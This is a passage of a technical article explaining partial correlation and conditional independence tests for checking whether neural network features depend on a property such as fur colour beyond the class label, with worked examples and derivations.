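# Partial correlation as a test of conditional independence for neural network features

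## Dependence that remains once the label is known

Partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are correlated after linear adjustment for a third. Machine learning researchers use it to test whether the features a neural network computes from an image are related to a property, such as an animal's colour or a patient's age, beyond what the image's class would explain.

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many simple units. Units in one layer combine the numbers from the layer below and pass the result to the layer above, as *Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* (2022) describes. Training sets the parameters that control how the units combine these numbers. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each class. The representation R is the list of numbers at the layer being examined. It may have thousands of entries or be only the final prediction.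 The label L is the correct class of the input, and the tested variable B is a property that may or may not be present in R.

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that tells cats from dogs. If most of the dogs in a collection of photographs have bright fur and most of the cats have dark fur, a network could use colour to tell them apart, even though colour doesn't indicate species in general. But the output of a network that ignored colour and used the shape of the muzzle would also correlate with fur colour, because the output depends on the species, and species and colour are correlated in these photographs.

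Such links are common, and often nobody is at fault. Dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion that they suspect is malignant, so the presence of a scale is correlated with the diagnosis. Photographs of aquaplaning have to be taken at a special facility because collecting them on the road is too dangerous, so the background is correlated with the state of the surface. In each case, one should expect a plain correlation between R and B whether or not the network exploits the shortcut.

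### Independence overall and within a class

Two variables are independent if knowing one tells nothing about the other. For variables with finitely many values this means

$$P(R=r, B=b) = P(R=r)\,P(B=b) \quad \text{for all } r \text{ and } b.$$

Conditional independence given L is the same requirement within every class:

$$P(R=r, B=b \mid L=l) = P(R=r \mid L=l)\,P(B=b \mid L=l) \quad \text{for all } r, b \text{ and } l \text{ with } P(L=l)>0.$$

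Conditional independence of the representation $R$ and the colour $B$ given the class $L$ is usually written $R \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid L$. Equivalently, $P(R=r \mid B=b, L=l) = P(R=r \mid L=l)$ whenever the left side is defined, so once the class is known, the colour does not help predict the representation. Shah (2025) gives an everyday example in *Conditional independence*. Height and literacy are associated in the whole population because most short people are children, but one would expect no association among six-year-olds.

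In the cats and dogs example, the collection has equal numbers of each, and 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats have bright fur. The classifier is right for 90 per cent of the animals in each class, whatever their colour. Each entry in the "dogs" and "cats" columns below is therefore a product. For example, the share of dogs that are bright and that the network calls "dog" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The last column is the average of the two classes.

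| Output R | Fur B | Among dogs | Among cats | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | bright | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| "dog" | dark | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| "cat" | bright | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| "cat" | dark | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Over all images, half the animals are bright and half the outputs are "dog", so if brightness and output were independent, every row of the last column would be 0.25. The value for bright animals with the output "dog" is 0.37. The output is "dog" for 74 per cent of bright animals and 26 per cent of dark ones, a correlation of 0.48. Within each class, the output is "dog" equally often for bright and dark animals (90 per cent of the time for dogs and 10 per cent for cats), so the whole correlation comes from mixing the two classes.

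The correlation between the classifier's output and colour also grows with the quality of the classifier. When two variables are conditionally independent given a label with two classes, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the label, here 0.8 for the output and 0.6 for colour. A perfect classifier would raise that product to 0.6 without using colour at all. Reimers and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model, in which a signal S in the image fixes the label, $L = \zeta S$, and the dataset ties colour to the same signal, $B = \alpha S + \text{noise}$. The perfect classifier outputs L, and its covariance with B is $\zeta\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(S)$. That is zero only if the signal never varies, the label does not depend on it, or the dataset has no colour bias. Within a class, though, the perfect classifier's output is constant and therefore independent of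 colour.

The reverse can also happen. The next table covers the same animals, with bright fur on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, but uses a different classifier.

| Output R | Fur B | Among dogs | Among cats | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | bright | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| "dog" | dark | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| "cat" | bright | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| "cat" | dark | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

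Over all images R and B are now exactly independent, so an audit based only on the last column would pass the network. Yet the network recognises 90 per cent of the dark dogs and only 60 per cent of the bright ones, and it mistakes 40 per cent of the dark cats for dogs but only 10 per cent of the bright ones. In both classes dark fur makes the answer "dog" more likely, by just enough to cancel the link between bright fur and dogs in the collection. This cancellation lowers accuracy to 66 per cent. No classifier whose answer is independent of colour can get more than 70 per cent of this collection right, so a training method that requires overall independence rules out the perfect classifier.

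Real data can show a similar pattern. University of Oxford's *Chapter 2 Conditional Independence*, a chapter of lecture notes, reproduces counts from 674 murder cases in Florida between 1976 and 1987. Courts sentenced 11 per cent of the white defendants and 8 per cent of the black defendants to death, so the sentence was nearly independent of the defendant's race. Where the victim was white, they sentenced 53 of 467 white defendants (11 per cent) and 11 of 48 black defendants (23 per cent) to death. Where the victim was black, they sentenced none of 16 white defendants and 4 of 143 black defendants to death. These counts are only a sample from the distribution of interest, and the notes add that even these differences are not statistically significant.

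### The question as a claim about a distribution

"Does R carry information about B beyond L?" sounds like a question about the network alone. It needs a population of inputs as well. Once training is over, the network is a fixed function, and R varies only because the images do. Draw an image at random from some population, record the triple (R, B, L), and the possible triples have a joint distribution. The answer to the question is "no" if under that distribution $R \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid L$, and "yes" if the equation for conditional independence fails in at least one class. (Where R is a list of continuous numbers, the equation has to hold for all ranges of values of R and B, not just for single values.)

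Given the label, a network's representation can depend on fur colour in one set of photographs but not in another, so a result for the training images may not hold for the images the network is later used on. The result also depends on how specific the label is. Fur colour is correlated with breed, so a network that detects breed from the shape of the head will have a representation that depends on colour among animals labelled "dog", though perhaps not among poodles.

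B also has to vary within the classes. Reimers and colleagues give the extreme case where every dog in the training set is bright and every cat is dark. Colour is then constant within each class, so conditional independence holds trivially, even for a network that uses only colour. A test can't show whether the network uses colour unless the data include some dark dogs or bright cats.

### Testing the claim

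We have only a finite number of images from the joint distribution, so the sample correlation will hardly ever be exactly zero, even under exact independence. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when the correlation is too far from zero to put down to chance. The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here $R \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid L$. The test statistic is a number calculated from the data that tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false, such as the absolute value of a correlation. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) recommends defining the p-value as the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. We reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below a cut-off α, which is fixed in advance and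 is often 0.05.

Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and a valid test commits it with probability at most α. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis is a type II error. The power of a test against a particular form of dependence is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when that dependence is present, which equals one minus the type II error rate. A test can have high power against one form of dependence and little power against another.

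For ordinary independence, a permutation test controls the type I error with almost no assumptions. Calculate the statistic T on the real data. Then shuffle the values of B among the images, which destroys any connection with R but leaves each variable's own distribution alone, and calculate the statistic again. Do this M times to get $T_1, \dots, T_M$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{m : T_m \ge T\}}{M+1}.$$

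If 12 of 999 shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, p is 13/1000. The added 1 counts the real pairing of R with B. Under independence, that pairing is one more random pairing, so its statistic is equally likely to fall at any rank among the others. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) points out that leaving the original order out of the comparison could produce a p-value of zero, which no valid test can allow. The test is valid at any sample size if the images are independent draws from one population.

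Given a few hundred images, this test would almost certainly reject when applied to the first table. The rejection would be correct, because R and B are dependent overall, but the hypothesis of interest is that they are independent given L. Shuffling colours across the whole collection makes bright fur as common among cats as among dogs, which destroys the link between B and L as well as the link between B and R. The colours must therefore be shuffled within each class. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, note that when the conditioning variable takes, say, only two values, the conditional problem reduces to running an ordinary independence test for each value and combining the results. For example, testing dogs and cats at a level of 2.5 per cent each keeps the overall type I error at 5 per cent or less. This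 reduction isn't available for a continuous conditioning variable, and they prove that in that case a test with valid type I error for every distribution has no power.

Failing to reject independence does not show that two variables are independent. Suppose the true correlation between R and B among the dogs is 0.1. The standard test at the 5 per cent level will detect it only about 17 per cent of the time with 100 photographs of dogs, and about 89 per cent of the time with 1,000. More data may not help if a unit responds to very bright and very dark fur alike. Its linear correlation with brightness can then be zero, and a test that relies on that correlation has no useful power to detect the dependence, however many images one collects.

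Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. One remedy he describes is an equivalence test. The researcher decides beforehand which correlations would be too small to matter, say those between −0.05 and 0.05, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true value lies above that range and that it lies below it. Rejecting both supports the claim that the correlation is negligible. The test covers only correlation, however, so the unit that responds to both extremes of brightness would pass.

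### Information is not use

R can carry information about B even when the network does not use B to reach its decision. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler built a toy case in which the right answer is known. They trained a very small network to tell noisy images of a box from noisy images of a cross. Seven small patterns of pixels occur in every box and in no cross, but the network had a single filter and could detect only one of them. Each of the seven still had a squared correlation above 0.975 with the network's output. The six patterns it did not detect correlated with the output because both vary with the label.

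A representation can also contain information that has no visible effect on the output. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examined a network that detects disease in chest X-rays. The patient's sex was clearly visible in the first principal component of the network's internal features, and race was visible in the third and fourth. The final scores showed no obvious pattern by sex or race. Inspecting scatter plots is a crude way to rule out an effect, but the case shows why the choice of layer matters, because a test on an inner layer can give a different answer from a test on the same network's prediction.

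Conditioning on the label removes the kind of correlation that misleads in the box-and-cross example. Reimers, Runge and Denzler also argue, from a causal model of how networks learn, that any remaining dependence shows that the network uses the feature. That conclusion requires causal assumptions that a joint distribution does not contain. The network that relies on breed would fail a test of independence from colour given the label "dog", even if repainting the animal left its output unchanged.

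## Partial correlation: definition, calculation and the Gaussian case

To calculate a partial correlation, one predicts R and B from L by linear regression and correlates the errors of the two predictions. For now, let R, B and L each be a single number, such as the activation of one unit, the brightness of an animal's fur and a class label coded as 0 for cats and 1 for dogs. The best linear prediction of R from L is

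$$\hat R = E(R) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}\,\bigl(L - E(L)\bigr),$$

and the residual $e_R = R - \hat R$ is what the regression line leaves unexplained. With $e_B$ defined in the same way for B, the partial correlation of R and B given L is

$$r_{RB\cdot L} = \mathrm{Corr}(e_R, e_B).$$

Both residuals are uncorrelated with L, so a correlation between them cannot come from a linear effect of L on R and B.

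### Calculation from correlations and from the inverse covariance matrix

The three pairwise correlations are enough to calculate the same number. Rescale R, B and L to have mean 0 and variance 1. The residuals are then $R - r_{RL}L$ and $B - r_{BL}L$. Multiplying them out gives a covariance of $r_{RB} - r_{RL}r_{BL}$, and their variances are $1 - r_{RL}^2$ and $1 - r_{BL}^2$, so

$$r_{RB\cdot L} = \frac{r_{RB} - r_{RL}\,r_{BL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RL}^2)(1-r_{BL}^2)}}.$$

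For the first classifier of cats and dogs in the previous section, the raw correlation of 0.48 equals the product of the two correlations with the label, 0.8 × 0.6, so the partial correlation is zero. For the second classifier, the raw correlation was zero, but the output's correlation with the label is 0.32, so the partial correlation is −0.192/(0.947 × 0.8), or about −0.25. An audit based on partial correlation would therefore have flagged the second classifier, which an audit based on raw correlation would have missed.

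If $r_{RL} = 0.8$ and $r_{BL} = 0.75$, their product is 0.6, so a raw correlation of 0.6 gives a partial correlation of 0. A raw correlation of 0.7 gives 0.1/(0.6 × 0.661), or about 0.25. A raw correlation of 0.5, which looks substantial, gives about −0.25.

One can also start from the covariance matrix Σ of all three variables and invert it. If $p_{RB}$ is the entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the row for R and the column for B, then

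$$r_{RB\cdot L} = -\frac{p_{RB}}{\sqrt{p_{RR}\,p_{BB}}}.$$

This works because the two-by-two block of $\Sigma^{-1}$ for R and B is the inverse of the covariance matrix of their residuals, and inverting a two-by-two covariance matrix reverses the sign of the off-diagonal entry. In the example with a raw correlation of 0.7, the entries are $p_{RB} = -0.68$, $p_{RR} = 2.97$ and $p_{BB} = 2.44$, which again give a partial correlation of 0.25.

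The residual definition and the inverse matrix both extend to several conditioning variables. With many units, though, using the inverse matrix can mean conditioning on more variables than intended. If Σ covers a thousand units along with B and L, its inverse's entry for unit 1 and B gives their partial correlation given L and the other 999 units. That value can be near zero because other units carry the same information about colour.

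### Fisher's z test

Suppose the partial correlation of 0.25 comes from a sample of 200 images. To test whether the true value is zero, Fisher's method transforms the sample value r to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

For Gaussian data, z is approximately normal with variance $1/(n-3-c)$, where n is the sample size and c is the number of conditioning variables (Penn State course notes, *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation*). The only change from the test for an ordinary correlation is the subtraction of c.

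With r = 0.252, n = 200 and c = 1, z is 0.258 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{196} = 1/14$. Dividing z by its standard error gives 3.6, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.0003. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38. A t-test with $n-2-c = 197$ degrees of freedom gives nearly the same result, t = 3.65. At this sample size, any partial correlation with an absolute value above about 0.14 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

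Small samples give much wider intervals. In an example from Penn State, 37 people took an intelligence test, and their scores for general information and for recognising similarities had a correlation of 0.77. Adjusting for their scores in arithmetic and picture completion lowers the correlation only to 0.71, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.84.

### Representations with many units

For a representation with many units, regress each unit on L and collect the residuals in a vector $e_R$. The partial multiple correlation is the largest correlation that any weighted sum $a^\top e_R$ can have with $e_B$. If $\Sigma_{RR\cdot L}$ is the covariance matrix of the units' residuals and s is the vector of their covariances with $e_B$, the best weights are $a = \Sigma_{RR\cdot L}^{-1}s$, and the square of the partial multiple correlation is

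$$r^2_{B(R)\cdot L} = \frac{s^\top \Sigma_{RR\cdot L}^{-1}\, s}{\mathrm{Var}(e_B)}.$$

The squared partial correlation is the share of B's residual variance, after regression on L, that R explains. In the single-unit example, L alone leaves 43.8 per cent of the variance of B unexplained. Adding R to the regression reduces this to 41.0 per cent, a relative reduction of 6.3 per cent, which matches the squared partial correlation (0.252² ≈ 0.063). *Kernel Partial Correlation Coefficient* (2020) points out that the raw drop in squared error depends on the units of B, whereas the ratio does not.

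Testing units one at a time can miss most of the information they jointly contain about B. Suppose the residual of unit 1 is $e_B + U$ and the residual of unit 2 is $U$, where $U$ is noise that is unrelated to B and has 15 times the variance of $e_B$. Unit 1 then has a partial correlation of 0.25 with B, and unit 2 has a partial correlation of 0. But subtracting the second residual from the first gives exactly $e_B$, so the partial multiple correlation between B and the two units is 1.

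If B is also a vector, such as the red, green and blue values of the fur, we choose weights $a$ for the units' residuals $e_R$ and weights $b$ for the components of $e_B$. The largest correlation between $a^\top e_R$ and $b^\top e_B$ over all choices of weights is the first partial canonical correlation. It is zero only if every unit's residual is uncorrelated with every component of $e_B$.

The freedom to choose weights also inflates these measures in a finite sample. If B is a single Gaussian variable, independent of d Gaussian units given L, the squared partial multiple correlation in the sample averages $d/(n-1-c)$. With d = 50 units, n = 200 images and c = 1 conditioning variable, this average is 50/198, which corresponds to a multiple correlation of about 0.5 by chance alone. With 198 or more units, the regression fits perfectly and the sample value is 1, whatever the population value.

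### Why zero means conditional independence for Gaussian variables

Variables are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of them has a normal distribution. For such variables, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to $R \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid L$. This holds because jointly Gaussian variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated.

The residuals $e_R$ and $e_B$ are uncorrelated with L. Apart from constants, they are weighted sums of R, B and L, so they are jointly Gaussian with L, and the pair $(e_R, e_B)$ is therefore independent of L. Fixing L shifts the means of R and B but does not change the distribution of their residuals, so R and B have the same correlation, $r_{RB\cdot L}$, at every value of L. If this correlation is zero, $e_R$ and $e_B$ are independent, which makes R and B independent at every value of L. Conversely, if R and B are conditionally independent given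 L, their correlation is zero at every value of L, so the partial correlation is zero.

When two variables are jointly Gaussian, the value at which one is fixed can change the other's mean but not its standard deviation. In Penn State's figures for male college students, mean weight in pounds is −180 plus 5 times height in inches, and the standard deviation of weight is 18.7 pounds at every height.

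Because of this equivalence, researchers with Gaussian data can use Fisher's z to test conditional independence. *The Dual PC Algorithm and the Role of Gaussianity for Structure Learning* (2021) describes how this test is used in the PC algorithm, which runs many such tests to work out which variables in a dataset are directly connected.

The proof used two properties of the Gaussian distribution. One is that the partial correlation equals the correlation at each fixed value of L, which is also true of many other distributions. The other is that zero correlation implies independence, which is true of very few others. Baba discusses both properties in the lecture slides *Correlation and dependence*.

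### When partial and conditional correlation coincide

The conditional correlation at l is the correlation of R and B among cases with L = l. It can differ from one value of L to another, while the partial correlation is a single number. To see how they are related, let $d_R(L) = E(R\mid L) - \hat R$ be the gap between the true mean of R at a given L and the regression line, and define $d_B(L)$ likewise. Then

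$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_R,e_B) = E\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(R,B\mid L)\bigr] + \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(d_R(L),\,d_B(L)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average covariance of R and B at fixed values of L. The second comes from curvature that the two regression lines miss. For zero partial correlation to mean conditional independence, the second term must be zero, which it is if the means of R and B at fixed L are linear in L. The dependence that remains at fixed L must also be linear and must not cancel when averaged over L, or the first term could be zero without conditional independence. Jointly Gaussian variables meet both requirements.

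If the means are linear in L and the conditional variances and covariance all change with L by the same factor, that factor cancels and the partial and conditional correlations are equal. For example, when a die is rolled 60 times, the numbers of ones and twos have a correlation of −0.2, because no roll can add to both counts. Let L be the number of sixes. Given L = l, the expected number of ones is (60 − l)/5, which is linear in l, and the variances and covariance are all proportional to 60 − l. The conditional correlation is −0.25 for every l below 60. The partial correlation is also (−0.2 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04) = −0.25.

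Baba, Shibata and Sibuya (2004), in *Partial correlation and conditional correlation as measures of conditional independence*, prove that partial and conditional correlation are equal for several families of distributions, including the multinomial (which covers the die), the multivariate hypergeometric (draws without replacement), the Dirichlet (proportions that add up to one) and the elliptical distributions (whose contours of equal density are ellipses). Baba and Sibuya (2005), in *Equivalence of Partial and Conditional Correlation Coefficients*, add two classes. In the first, the variables have a fixed sum and all their correlations are negative. In the second, the variables are independent draws from a distribution whose parameter is random, which makes all the correlations positive, as with three Poisson counts that share a rate drawn from a gamma distribution.

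Equality of the *covariances* is a stricter condition. It holds only if the means are linear and the conditional covariance matrix is the same at every value of L. Baba, Shibata and Sibuya found no family except the Gaussian that satisfies this. Otneim and Tjøstheim (2019), in *The Locally Gaussian Partial Correlation*, restate the condition but wrongly claim that the elliptical family also satisfies it. Kelker proved in 1970 that an elliptical distribution with a constant conditional covariance must be Gaussian, a theorem cited in *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (Rossell and Zwiernik, 2020).

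### Conditional independence with a nonzero partial correlation

Under conditional independence, the average covariance at fixed L is zero, but the curvature term can be nonzero. Nordhausen and Tyler (2014), in *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods*, call this a lesser-known result and note that the curvature term is zero if both variables have conditional means that are linear in L. By the covariance formula, it is enough for one of the two means to be linear.

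Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, give an example in which the partial correlation can be arbitrarily close to 1. Let L be standard normal, and let R and B each equal L² plus independent noise with variance σ². Both are uncorrelated with L because L² is the same for positive and negative values of L. The regression lines are therefore flat, and adjusting for L removes nothing. The partial correlation equals the raw correlation, 2/(2 + σ²), which is 0.95 for σ² = 0.1.

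The partial correlation can also have the wrong sign. If R = L² + e and B = L² − e, where e is noise with variance σ², their correlation at any fixed L is −1, yet their partial correlation is (2 − σ²)/(2 + σ²), or 0.90 for σ² = 0.1. When σ² = 2 it is zero, so curvature can also hide a perfect linear dependence. Vargha, Bergman and Delaney (2013), in *Interpretation problems of the partial correlation with nonnormally distributed variables*, warn of such reversals and recommend adjusting for a function of L, in most cases its square. Regressing on both L and L² solves the problem here, but one has to know which function to include. When L is a class label, the choice is easy because one indicator variable per class can fit any set of class means.

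Thresholding a variable can also make its conditional mean nonlinear, so a partial correlation can be nonzero even when two variables are conditionally independent. Suppose L is a Gaussian severity score, R records whether L is above its median, and B records whether a second Gaussian score, which has a correlation of 0.9 with L, is above its own median. Once L is known, R is a constant and therefore independent of B. However, the partial correlation of R and B given L is 0.33, according to the formulas in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence* (Vargha, Rudas and colleagues, 1996). That paper traced and corrected the error in a 1940 textbook, which had concluded that the partial correlation had to be zero.

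Partial correlations based on ranks have the same problem. Korn (1984), in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*, studied Pearson's partial correlation, defined above, and versions based on Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Tau is the share of pairs of cases that two variables put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, and rho is the correlation of the ranks. Under conditional independence, none of the three has to approach zero as the sample grows.

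In the earlier example, the variables are Gaussian with correlations of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6, so R and B are conditionally independent given L and Pearson's partial correlation is zero. The same formula gives 0.13 with the corresponding values of tau and 0.01 with those of rho. If the variables have variance 1, replacing R and B with their exponentials keeps them conditionally independent, but their conditional means are no longer linear in L and Pearson's partial correlation rises to 0.20. The conditional covariance is still zero, which agrees with a result of Baba, Shibata and Sibuya that for Gaussian variables, zero conditional covariance remains equivalent to conditional independence after any monotone transformation of each variable.

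### Zero partial correlation with conditional dependence

A zero partial correlation does not imply conditional independence, even when the conditional means are linear. Let L and e be independent standard normal variables, with B = L + e and R = L + e². Both means are linear in L. Given L, B determines R, but the partial correlation is zero because e and e² are uncorrelated. The unit in the previous section that responds to both extremes of brightness behaves like this. The partial correlation can also be zero when the covariance at fixed L is positive for some values of L and negative for others, and averages to zero.

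Elliptical distributions show how much the second requirement matters. Their conditional means are linear, and their partial correlation equals the conditional correlation at every value of L. But Baba, Shibata and Sibuya prove that two variables in an elliptical distribution can be conditionally independent only if the distribution is Gaussian. In other commonly used elliptical distributions, a shared random factor scales all the variables, so an extreme value of one tends to come with extreme values of the others. Rossell and Zwiernik give 1/(k − 1) as the correlation between the squares of two uncorrelated variables from a joint t-distribution with k degrees of freedom. For k = 5, this correlation is 0.25.

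In the elliptical family, a zero partial correlation still rules out more than linear dependence. Rossell and Zwiernik prove that every transformation of R then has zero covariance with B at fixed L, provided that the covariance exists. The example with e² therefore cannot arise in this family. Finding the dependence between the squares requires transforming both variables, as maximal partial correlation does.

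## Why a discrete label makes linear adjustment exact

In most of the examples where partial correlation was nonzero despite conditional independence, the means of R and B given L were curved functions of L, which a straight line could not fit. A class label takes only k values, so the mean of R given L takes at most k values. A regression with one free parameter per class fits these values exactly.

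### Every function of a label is linear in its one-hot code

Number the classes from 1 to k and replace the label with k indicator variables, where $D_j$ is 1 if L = j and 0 otherwise. With four classes, an image of class 2 has the one-hot code (0, 1, 0, 0). Then for any function h, however irregular,

$$h(L) = h(1)\,D_1 + h(2)\,D_2 + \dots + h(k)\,D_k,$$

because for an image of class j every term except the j-th is zero. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the indicators, so h is linear in the code.

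The conditional mean E(R | L) is one such function, and its weights are the class means. Among all functions of L, it predicts R with the smallest mean squared error. Linear regression looks for the best prediction among weighted sums of the indicators. Since the best prediction of all is one of those sums, the regression returns it. *Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, calls a regression "saturated" when it has a separate parameter for every possible combination of values of the covariates. (The k indicators always add up to 1, so a regression with an intercept must leave one of them out. The fitted values are the same whichever one it is.)

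One can also reach this result from the residual. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing a concept from a network's features, proves that a feature has zero covariance with every indicator exactly when its mean is the same in every class. The proof is one line:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R, D_j) = P(L=j)\,\bigl(E(R\mid L=j) - E(R)\bigr).$$

Least squares produces a residual that has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every indicator. Putting $e_R$ in place of R in the identity shows that the residual must have mean zero within each class as well. The fitted value for each class is therefore the class mean, and

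$$e_R = R - E(R\mid L).$$

In practice this means averaging R over the images of each class and subtracting that average, which is a vector when the representation has many units. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues do this in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* to test skin lesion classifiers. They subtract class means from both the network's prediction and the tested feature, then use the squared correlation of the residuals as their statistic.

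### The within-class formula

The previous section split the covariance of the residuals into the average covariance at fixed L and a term for curvature that the regression lines miss. With one-hot coding the regressions miss nothing, so only the first term remains. The same holds for the variances: the variance of a residual is the average variance within the classes. Writing $p_l$ for the share of class l,

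$$r_{RB\cdot L} = \frac{\sum_l p_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,B\mid L=l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l p_l\,\mathrm{Var}(R\mid L=l)\;\sum_l p_l\,\mathrm{Var}(B\mid L=l)}}.$$

If R and B are conditionally independent given L, every covariance in the numerator is zero, and so is the partial correlation. This holds without a Gaussian assumption, as long as R and B have finite variances and each varies within at least one class. A nonzero partial correlation in the population therefore proves that R and B are dependent in at least one class.

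This remains true if we replace R and B with f(R) and g(B), because transforming two independent variables separately leaves them independent. So with a one-hot label, transformations can't create a spurious partial correlation the way taking exponentials did in the previous section, and it makes sense to search over them.

The formula reproduces the earlier result for the second cat-and-dog classifier, whose output was independent of fur colour overall. The covariance of output and colour is 0.48 − 0.66 × 0.8 = −0.048 among dogs and 0.02 − 0.34 × 0.2 = −0.048 among cats. In both classes the variance is 0.2244 for the output and 0.16 for colour. The partial correlation is −0.048/√(0.2244 × 0.16), or about −0.25.

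The raw covariance of R and B adds a second part, which comes from differences between the classes. For two classes, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write this part as

$$q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\rho_1-\rho_0),$$

where q is the share of class 1, μ is a class's mean of R, and ρ is the share of its images that have the property B. For the second classifier it is 0.25 × 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.048, which exactly offsets the within-class covariance. He and colleagues draw a general conclusion about methods that edit a representation until its overall covariance with B is zero. If B is associated with the label and the class means of the edited representation still differ, the between-class part is not zero. At least one class must then have a nonzero covariance of its own.

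The partial correlation is a weighted sum of the correlations within the classes. Each class's weight is proportional to the class's share times the standard deviations of R and B within the class. The weights add up to 1 if the ratio of the two standard deviations is the same in every class, and to less than 1 otherwise.

The chest radiographs that He and colleagues use illustrate the size of the effect. L is whether the patient has a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and B is whether a chest tube is visible. Tubes appear in 39 per cent of the 3,196 images with a pneumothorax and in 1 per cent of the 16,041 images without one. For a unit whose variance is the same in both groups, the partial correlation is 0.37 times the correlation in the pneumothorax group plus 0.39 times the correlation in the other group. The pneumothorax group counts almost as much as the other group, which is five times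 larger, because the presence of a tube varies much more within it. A correlation of 0.3 in both groups would give a partial correlation of 0.23.

### What goes wrong with numeric codes

Datasets often store classes as integers, and an analyst might mistakenly regress on that integer. Suppose three equally likely classes have codes 0, 1 and 2, and R and B each have class means of 0, 1 and 0, plus independent noise with variance 1. Within a class only the noise varies, so R and B are conditionally independent given the class.

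| Code of the class | Mean of R and of B | Value on the regression line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The covariance of R with the code is zero because the mean of R rises and then falls by the same amount. The regression line is therefore flat at the overall mean, 1/3, and adjustment removes none of the label's effect. The gaps between the label means and this line are the same for R and B, so the residuals have a covariance of (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9. Each residual has variance 1 + 2/9 = 11/9, so the partial correlation is 2/11, or about 0.18, whereas with one-hot coding it is 0.

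With 200 images, Fisher's z test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly reject conditional independence roughly 70 per cent of the time, and with 1,000 images it would do so almost always. Training a classifier moves the classes apart, which makes the error larger. With class means of 0, 3 and 0, for example, the partial correlation is 2/3.

Renumbering the classes changes the result too. If the class with mean 1 is coded 2 instead of 1, the line fits better and the partial correlation falls to 1/19, or about 0.05. A numeric code can also hide dependence. In the original numbering, a correlation of −2/9 between the two noise terms would exactly cancel the spurious covariance and make the partial correlation zero.

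Reimers and colleagues treat L as a single number in their proof that a perfect classifier satisfies conditional independence. This works because their model is linear in L, but the same formula would fail for ten classes numbered 0 to 9. A numeric code can work well when it measures an amount. In *Regression Recap*, Angrist (2014) regresses the log weekly earnings of 409,435 men on their years of schooling. The straight line explains 96.6 per cent of the variation in average earnings across the 21 levels of schooling, so replacing years of schooling with an indicator for each level would change little.

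### Two classes and two covariates

With only two classes, linear adjustment is exact for any two different numeric codes, such as 0 and 1 or −5 and 12, provided that the regression has an intercept. This is because a straight line can pass through both class means whatever the codes are. The calculations for cats and dogs in the previous section, which coded the label as 0 or 1, were therefore exact.

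Linear adjustment can fail with two binary covariates, because they form four groups, and a regression with an intercept and one indicator per covariate has only three parameters, too few to fit four arbitrary means. Suppose we condition on both the species and which of two cameras took the photograph, and the four combinations are equally common. Let R and B both have mean 1 for dogs taken with camera 1 and cats taken with camera 2, and mean 0 for the other two groups, with independent noise of variance 1. Both features then average 1/2 for each species and for each camera, so the regression without a product term predicts 1/2 for every photograph. The partial correlation is (1/4)/(5/4) = 0.2, even though R and B are conditionally independent. Adding the product of the two indicators lets the regression fit all four means, and the partial correlation becomes 0.

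Loh and Wainwright (2012), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, found the same problem in a network of four binary variables linked in a ring. Variables 2 and 4 are independent given variables 1 and 3, yet the inverse covariance matrix has no zeros. The partial correlation between 2 and 4 should be zero but is about 0.003 at their parameter values, a tiny error. When they added the product of variables 1 and 3 as a fifth variable, the matrix entry for 2 and 4 became zero. *Structure estimation for mixed graphical models in high-dimensional data* (2015) extends this method to data that mix discrete and continuous variables, as when R is a unit's activation and the covariates are classes.

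The simplest way to include every interaction is to treat each combination of values as a separate class, but the number of classes grows quickly. Seven diagnoses, two sexes and 18 age groups make 252 classes. A dataset of 10,000 images would then have about 40 images per class on average, and many classes would have far fewer.

### Rare classes and soft labels

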